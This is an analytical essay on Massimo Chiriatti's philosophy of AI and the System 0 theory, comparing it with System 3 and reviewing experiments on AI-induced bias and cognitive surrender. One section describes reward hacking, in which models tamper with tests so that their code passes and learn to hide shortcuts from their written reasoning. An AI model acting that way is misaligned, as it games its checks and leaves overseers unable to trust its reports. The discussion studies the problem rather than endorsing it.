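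He relies on the same point when he says that machines cannot have common sense, which he describes as implicit knowledge that nobody stores anywhere. His example is a self-driving car that mistakes a snowman for a person at the side of the road. Such a mistake shows that one system lacks a piece of knowledge, not that no machine could acquire it. In 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could hardly do so without filling in much of what their instructions leave out.

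Chiriatti also writes that AI does not yet know how to "learn how to learn". This was doubtful even when he wrote it. OpenAI's researchers had reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and described this as a form of meta-learning. AI systems now also do some of the research that improves how later systems learn.

### Whether consciousness can be computed

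The essay's claim that "consciousness is incomputable" could mean either that no computer can reproduce what a conscious brain does, or that a computer could reproduce it and still feel nothing. Searle held only the second view. He compared a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. He also thought that brains are a kind of machine, so an artificial machine might be conscious too if it had the right physical powers.

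Searle's position is narrower than Chiriatti's wording suggests. Juan Carlos De Martin, an Italian computer engineer, sides with Searle in Creatori di Futuro's *Chiediamoci quali sono i costi nascosti dell'intelligenza artificiale* and does not expect AI to reach a human level. He attributes this to how little scientists know about the human mind, but accepts that a machine with something like human intelligence is possible in principle. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, quoted in the Italian cultural magazine Doppiozero, goes further. He says that consciousness lies in the architecture of the brain and that people will one day be able to simulate it in machines, though he does not think AI has done this yet.

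The 2022 manifesto covers only "narrow" AI, which works in specific fields. It avoids the hardest version of the question by leaving out artificial general intelligence, which it calls "perhaps possible" but beyond its authors' horizon. That limit was reasonable for a short text about factories and offices, but it is harder to keep to now that single models can write software, prove theorems and give medical advice. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Il tasso di sconto della coscienza artificiale* (2026) argues that the architectures a general intelligence would need largely match the features that theories of consciousness treat as indicators of consciousness. If so, companies that pursue general intelligence may build many of those features, whether or not they intend to. This would not show that their systems were conscious, because the theories may be wrong.

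### Who sets the goals

The manifesto says that the machine has no goal of its own and that people give it one. The essay agrees, but it also says that AI is taking on "an autonomy of its own" because people delegate more and more to it, and that an object is "becoming a subject".

Part of this tension is easy to resolve, because AI can be autonomous in how it pursues a goal without choosing the goal itself, like a taxi driver who picks the route to the address a passenger gives. The manifesto calls this "inanimate autonomy". But that does not explain how a mere calculator of symbols could be turning into a subject. Chiriatti also describes a program that works out from a reader's reactions whether it has persuaded them, and changes its tone until it succeeds. Someone chose persuasion as the goal, but no human governs the program while it interacts with the reader.

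The more serious difficulty is that developers give a modern model its goals indirectly, by scoring its behaviour during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. For example, a model that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can fix the code, as the developers intended, or tamper with the tests, and the score rewards both.

Developers call the tampering "reward hacking". They encounter it in practice, and it is hard to train away. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if developers penalise a model for the shortcuts it mentions there, it may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

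Chiriatti could correctly reply that humans wrote the score and the model only followed it, which preserves the claim that AI's goals do not come from nowhere. However, he advises people to choose the goals, and choosing them does not ensure that a model will learn them. A lack of chosen goals also separates machines from people less neatly than he suggests, since his essay says that nature gives humans some involuntary goals, such as reproduction.

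His language has loosened since he wrote the essay. In Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025), he told Edoardo Lisi about Lenovo's planned "Super Agents", which would coordinate several specialised AI agents. He said these agents understand language, perceive, decide and act. In the essay, he denied that machines understand or really decide, and asked people to be honest and precise in the words they use about them. He was speaking for Lenovo in the interview, and companies describe their products this way, so his wording is weak evidence that he changed his mind. In the same interview he called AI a tool that human intent must guide. Five months later he told Bandieri that AI was an artefact and not a moral agent.

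### Responsibility and governance

Chiriatti's view of responsibility is sounder than the philosophy he bases it on, and does not really depend on it. He writes that the technical complexity of a system that makes decisions for a community must not excuse the people who designed and built it. They would be responsible even if the system were conscious, just as employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work.

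A harder problem is how people can answer for a result that nobody can explain. Chiriatti accepts that AI is often a "black box". He wants developers to document how they designed a system, what data they fed it and how it learns. He also insists that its goal must always be transparent, even when its workings are not. This would help an investigator trace a biased outcome to its source. It would help less with reward hacking, where the developers' goal may be clear but the model has learned something else.

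In the 2026 interview he shifted the focus from designers to the organisations that use AI. He said the important question is "who has the authority to disagree" with the system. If a company does not give its staff that authority, AI governs their decisions instead of supporting them. This is probably his most useful practical point. A bank can tell its loan officers that they have the final say, but most will follow the software's recommendation if they have to justify only the decisions that depart from it. The manifesto had treated errors more lightly, arguing that mistakes in digital work cost almost nothing and that firms should experiment. That is fair when a factory is testing its sensors, but not when software wrongly refuses someone a loan.

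In his essay, Chiriatti also warns of monopoly and says that the first inventor of a superior AI, or the institutions in charge of it, could subdue humanity. He proposes international research centres, more research funding, easier visas for talented people, several competing centres of innovation and more data in local languages. The work would begin with the environment and public health. These measures would spread expertise, but none would stop a company that was already far ahead.

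When Lisi asked him whether knowledge was passing into the hands of a few companies, Chiriatti said yes, and called for plurality, transparency and governance. He then cited Lenovo's internal committee on responsible AI. He had earlier recommended Lenovo's ready-trained models and its tools that run on a customer's own device. Lenovo sells the hardware for this, and running a model locally reduces dependence on the big cloud companies but does not change who trained the model.

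Both the essay and the parliamentary testimony end with the question of what people should make happen instead of what will happen. This is a good corrective to the fatalism in a lot of writing about AI. But choosing well requires some idea of what each choice would lead to, and Chiriatti also makes forecasts. A legislator who accepted his prediction that jobs need not disappear would have less reason to pay for Morese's retraining breaks than one who rejected it.

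## System 0, the idea that AI acts before human thought

Chiriatti's advice that people should choose AI's goals assumes that their choices are their own, but his idea of System 0 puts that in doubt. System 0 is his name for AI as a layer outside the brain that selects and frames information before System 1 (fast intuition) and System 2 (slow deliberation) engage. Software now clearly selects much of what people think about. Chiriatti and his co-authors also claim, on much weaker evidence, that this software is becoming part of people's minds and can bring outsiders' goals into them.

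### Four versions of the idea

Chiriatti introduced System 0 in *Incoscienza artificiale* in 2021. In a later English essay, he defines it as any software that stands between people and reality and shows them a particular version of it. This definition is very broad and would include even a bar chart in a spreadsheet. Chiriatti connects System 0 with the framing effect, in which the way information is presented influences people's choices. For example, patients are more willing to accept an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. System 0 learns from data by classifying and predicting, and it suggests decisions. He also calls it a "third hemisphere" of the brain, outside the body.

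*The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024), a two-page comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, narrows the idea to AI systems that work from data. It describes System 0 as "a distinct psychological system" that arises from the interaction between a person and many AI systems, and no longer as a program. For general readers, *AI Is Changing the Way We Think* (Riva and Chiriatti, 2024) gives the example of choosing a restaurant. System 1 reacts to the photos and System 2 compares reviews and prices, but an app has already picked the restaurants using the person's past choices.

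In the third version, *System 0*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) argued that AI meets the main conditions for being an extension of the mind. They also warned that AI can narrow people's thinking by amplifying their biases and by sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In response, they offered seven design frameworks. Under four of them, AI should help users become more independent, leave people the tasks they do better, sometimes disagree with users, and let them see and control its influence. The other three cover wider access to expertise, the emotional side of mental work, and how the relationship with AI changes over time.

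*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, June 2026) introduces "cognitive colonization" and is darker in tone than the 2025 paper. The earlier paper described AI as a partner with faults that good design could correct, while the new one presents a person whom AI has partly remade from within.

Several people deserve credit for this work. Chiriatti coined the name and is first author in 2024 and 2025, and the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini is first author in 2026. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who directs Università Cattolica's Humane Technology Lab, is the last author, a place that often goes to the senior researcher. He has also developed the idea in a paper of his own. The university's *Prof. Riva Publishes in Nature* (2024) presented the comment as Riva's work, "in collaboration with Massimo Chiriatti and other experts". This gives the wrong impression of where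 System 0 came from, since Chiriatti's book had appeared three years earlier.

### An AI summary above the search results

The 2026 paper's first example is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Suppose a homeowner asks Google whether to repair her twelve-year-old boiler or replace it. The software finds and ranks pages, and a language model condenses a few of them into a short answer. The answer is that boilers of that age are usually worth replacing, followed by a list of the savings from a new one.

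System 1 receives a fluent, confident answer, and she leans toward a new boiler before comparing anything. System 2 can then check the savings against the price. But if the software left out a page explaining that a cheap part fixes most faults in her model, she cannot weigh that fact and does not know it is missing. She also cannot see the rule the software used to select the pages. She could scroll down or search again, but she would first need a reason to doubt the summary.

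This is the most convincing part of the theory because it explains how AI can mislead even a careful thinker. Kahneman called the weakness involved "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information they have and seldom ask what is missing.

The example fits the theory's timing less well. Ganapini and colleagues say that System 0 operates before the user has formulated a question. The homeowner typed hers before she saw the summary, so the summary came before her judgement but not before her thinking. A feed of recommended videos would be a better example, since nobody asks for a particular video.

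### The extended mind

The claim that AI can be part of the mind comes from a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that because Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts it without question, it does for him what memory does for other people and is part of his mind.

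A search summary does not replace a mental function as clearly. Chiriatti and colleagues therefore use criteria from another philosopher, Richard Heersmink, who treats integration as a matter of degree. It depends on how information flows between person and tool, how reliable and lasting the connection is, how much the person trusts the tool, how easy it is to use and understand, how closely it fits the person, and how much it changes their abilities. One search about a boiler would score low, while ten years of asking Google first and believing the answer would score much higher.

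A high score shows that a person and a tool work closely together. Concluding that the tool is part of the person's mind requires a further argument, and Ganapini and colleagues admit that they cannot fully justify this step in their paper. Critics of the extended mind thesis have long objected that a thing can constantly affect thinking without being part of it.

Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) usefully distinguish between AI that forms part of a person's thinking, AI that complements it and AI that substitutes for it. Ganapini and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had become worse at finding their own way. They take this as a sign of integration, but it looks at least as much like substitution. They also cite the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs. This fits poorly with the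 theory, which predicts that people will experience the AI's output as their own.

### The four conditions of colonization

Otto wrote his notebook himself, so it served his purposes. The companies behind AI systems have purposes of their own. Ganapini and colleagues say that colonization occurs when a system meets four conditions together:

- The person relies on the system habitually and takes up its results as their own. The homeowner would say "I think old boilers should go", not "Google says so".
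- Outsiders set what the system aims at, for instance keeping users engaged.
- The person cannot see this aim when using the system.
- The person would reject the system's influence after reflecting on it.

The first three conditions describe the situation, and the fourth explains why it is bad. A calculator does not meet the second condition because it computes whatever the user asks. The paper also distinguishes colonization from deference, in which people more or less knowingly rely on an authority, and from manipulation, in which someone pushes them from outside. Colonization involves no authority that the person could refuse and no outside pressure that they could notice.

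Ganapini and colleagues call colonization a theoretical construct, not something researchers have already isolated. They list a dozen findings and phenomena from other work, one of which they label speculative, and explain how each fits System 0, but they ran no experiment.

In 2026 the same four authors, with Chiriatti listed first, also published an article on AI, consumer attention and brand strategy in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Its subject is related to the warning about colonization, because advertisers are among the outsiders who would most like to influence what an AI system recommends.

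### System 3 and cognitive surrender

The best-tested rival to System 0 comes from the Wharton School. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, AI reasoning that takes place outside the brain. People can use it to help them think, as they would a calculator, or adopt its answer with little or no scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) already presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people.

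Shaw and Nave tested this with seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and confidently defend the tempting wrong answer on others.

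The first study had 359 participants, 238 of them with access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the problems, and followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The second study, with 485 participants, gave some of them only 30 seconds per problem. Those in this group who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of problems correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. In the third study, with 450 participants, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first and third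 studies.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot clearly changed people's answers, but the rate at which they followed bad advice overstates its influence. In the first study, people without the chatbot already got 54.2% of the problems wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come most easily to mind. Faulty advice raised the error rate to 68.5%. The effect on people who consulted the chatbot was presumably larger, because this figure includes the many problems on which people did not consult it. Shaw and Nave also count every wrong answer that matches the chatbot's as surrender, though some participants may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

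In their 2026 critique, Ganapini and colleagues object that System 3 covers only people who stop to consult an AI, whereas AI increasingly works in the background. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but not of the theory, because Shaw and Nave include an "autopilot" route, in which an AI's output leads to a response without any internal thinking. They cite the 2024 comment on System 0 for this route. They also write that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own, and that repeated use may retrain intuition. Ganapini and colleagues consider both effects difficult for System 3 to explain.

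It also argues that people can surrender only to something outside themselves, so System 3 cannot be a system of the mind. Shaw and Nave already define System 3 as outside the mind, so this is mostly an objection to the word "system".

### Thinkframes

According to Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, Francesco Branda uses "Thinkframes" to extend System 0 from the individual to settings where AI connects many people, such as social networks and collaborative platforms. Branda thinks a group may watch the flow of information more critically than a lone user would. Guido Cassinadri treats Thinkframes as environments that affect people's thinking without being part of anyone's mind. Both think the main danger is that people come to interpret the world in more similar ways.

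Bianchini doubts that the concept is precise enough. Researchers already study how groups think with shared tools, and Branda does not clearly explain what AI adds. Bianchini finds System 0 somewhat clearer on this point but thinks it also needs refinement.

Ganapini and colleagues reply that people share an environment, whereas AI adapts to each of them. But they also use System 0 to explain why people who write with AI produce more similar work, because, they argue, everyone's AI has similar training and goals. Riva, in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), warns that System 0 splits shared reality into personal versions. Both effects may be real, but a theory that predicts both has to explain when to expect each.

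### Bias that outlasts the AI

The authors' most important evidence for colonization comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and judged whether dark or light cells were more numerous, which supposedly revealed a disease. Some also saw a label that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's recommendation. The label was wrong for every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for the rest.

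In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. In the second, with 199 people, those using the AI lost access to it partway through. Their error rate on the critical samples fell from 35% to 18%, still well above the other group's, which was 6% before the removal and 5% after. In the third, with 197 people, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37% with the AI to 33% after its removal. People who had used the AI also tended to extend its error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

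Ganapini and colleagues say this directly tests for colonization, but the experiment meets few of their conditions. The labels did not adapt to individual participants, who saw them in a single session, so habits had little time to form. The influence was not well hidden either, as 58% of the AI's users in the second experiment and 80.7% of participants in the third noticed that it made mistakes. Vicente and Matute suggest that people either learned the wrong rule or needed time to start paying close attention again. A bad teacher could have the same effect without becoming part of the pupils' minds.

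A later study gives some support to the claim that vigilance alone is not enough. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired, but warned people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

### Newspapers, doctors and secretaries

An obvious objection to System 0 is that newspapers have always filtered reality too. Ganapini and colleagues answer that a newspaper sends everyone the same thing, while AI learns from each reader and adjusts, usually without the reader noticing. That distinguishes AI from a newspaper but not from a good secretary, who decides which letters reach the boss, learns what the boss likes and does most of this unseen. Clark and Chalmers suggested that a secretary might hold some of a person's beliefs. If so, a disloyal secretary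 could colonize an employer without any AI, and AI mainly adds scale.

That is a problem because Ganapini and colleagues use the same argument against System 3. They say that following a chatbot is ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis, and that greater scale or speed would not justify a new cognitive system.

There is some evidence that people defer more to AI than to other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and their answers were slightly biased. An algorithm that learned from those answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who worked with the algorithm then became more biased themselves. The bias grew significantly more than when people interacted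 only with other people, and participants often did not realize how much the AI had influenced them.

Part of the reason was how people regarded AI. The Debrief, a news site, reports that they were less likely to follow the same kind of advice when the researchers told them it came from a person, and that accurate AI improved people's judgement. Ganapini and colleagues treat the amplification as evidence for System 0. But it supports System 3 at least as well, since people who trust a source for being an AI are reacting to something outside themselves.

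### Integrated but not native

If AI is part of a person's mind, it is unclear how it could colonize that mind. Ganapini and colleagues concede that System 1 also produces biases that people would reject on reflection, and nobody calls that colonization. They answer that AI can be "integrated" without being "native". System 1 is native because it belongs to the brain and developed with the person. AI joins later and runs outside the brain, so it can keep serving goals the person never chose. They compare AI to a naturalised citizen, who has full citizenship but was not born with it.

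This answer uses location to decide what is native, although the extended mind thesis holds that it does not matter whether a process happens inside the head. It also conflicts with the authors' best evidence. They say that System 1 is native "whatever its content". When Vicente and Matute took the AI away, the bias that remained was in the participants' brains, so it was native by this definition.

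A company's control over its AI would better explain why dependence on AI is a special risk. The company can change the AI overnight and bias the homeowner's next hundred searches differently, but nobody can change a prejudice she picked up as a child that way. This explanation requires no claim about what is native to the mind.

### An experiment to separate the theories

Riva proposes taking AI away after people have got used to it and measuring what changes. That would help, but Vicente and Matute's results show that a bias can persist after the AI is removed for ordinary reasons. A stronger experiment would run for months and vary several things at once.

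Researchers could give people a consumer advice service that slightly favours replacing appliances over repairing them. Some people would see AI summaries automatically, and others would see the same summaries only on request. Some summaries would adapt to the reader, while others would be the same for everyone. Participants would discuss their choices in groups, only some of which used the slanted service. Finally, the researchers would withdraw the summaries and test everyone's judgement. The theories suggest different results, though they don't make exact forecasts.

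| Comparison | System 3 | System 0 | Thinkframes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic or on request | Slant depends on how readily people accept the answer | Stronger when automatic | Depends mainly on the group |
| Adapted or the same for all | Little difference if people trust both equally | Stronger when adapted | Stronger when the group shares it |
| After withdrawal | Fades, unless use has retrained intuition | Persists, most in habitual users | Persists while the group keeps the slant |

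Another group should receive the same advice from a human editor. If its members became just as biased, ordinary learning would be enough to explain the result. To test the fourth condition of colonization, the researchers should also reveal the slant at the end and ask participants whether they accept its influence.

Even this would not establish that the AI had become part of anyone's mind, because a strong outside influence could produce the same behaviour. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI does become part of a person's mind: the person and the AI adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the mental process, and each affects the other. Anyone who denies that an AI meeting these criteria is part of the mind must identify what it lacks or reject functionalism, the view that the role something plays makes it a mental state. The question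 matters less to the homeowner, because a hidden slant that makes her lose a working boiler is just as harmful if it comes from outside her mind.
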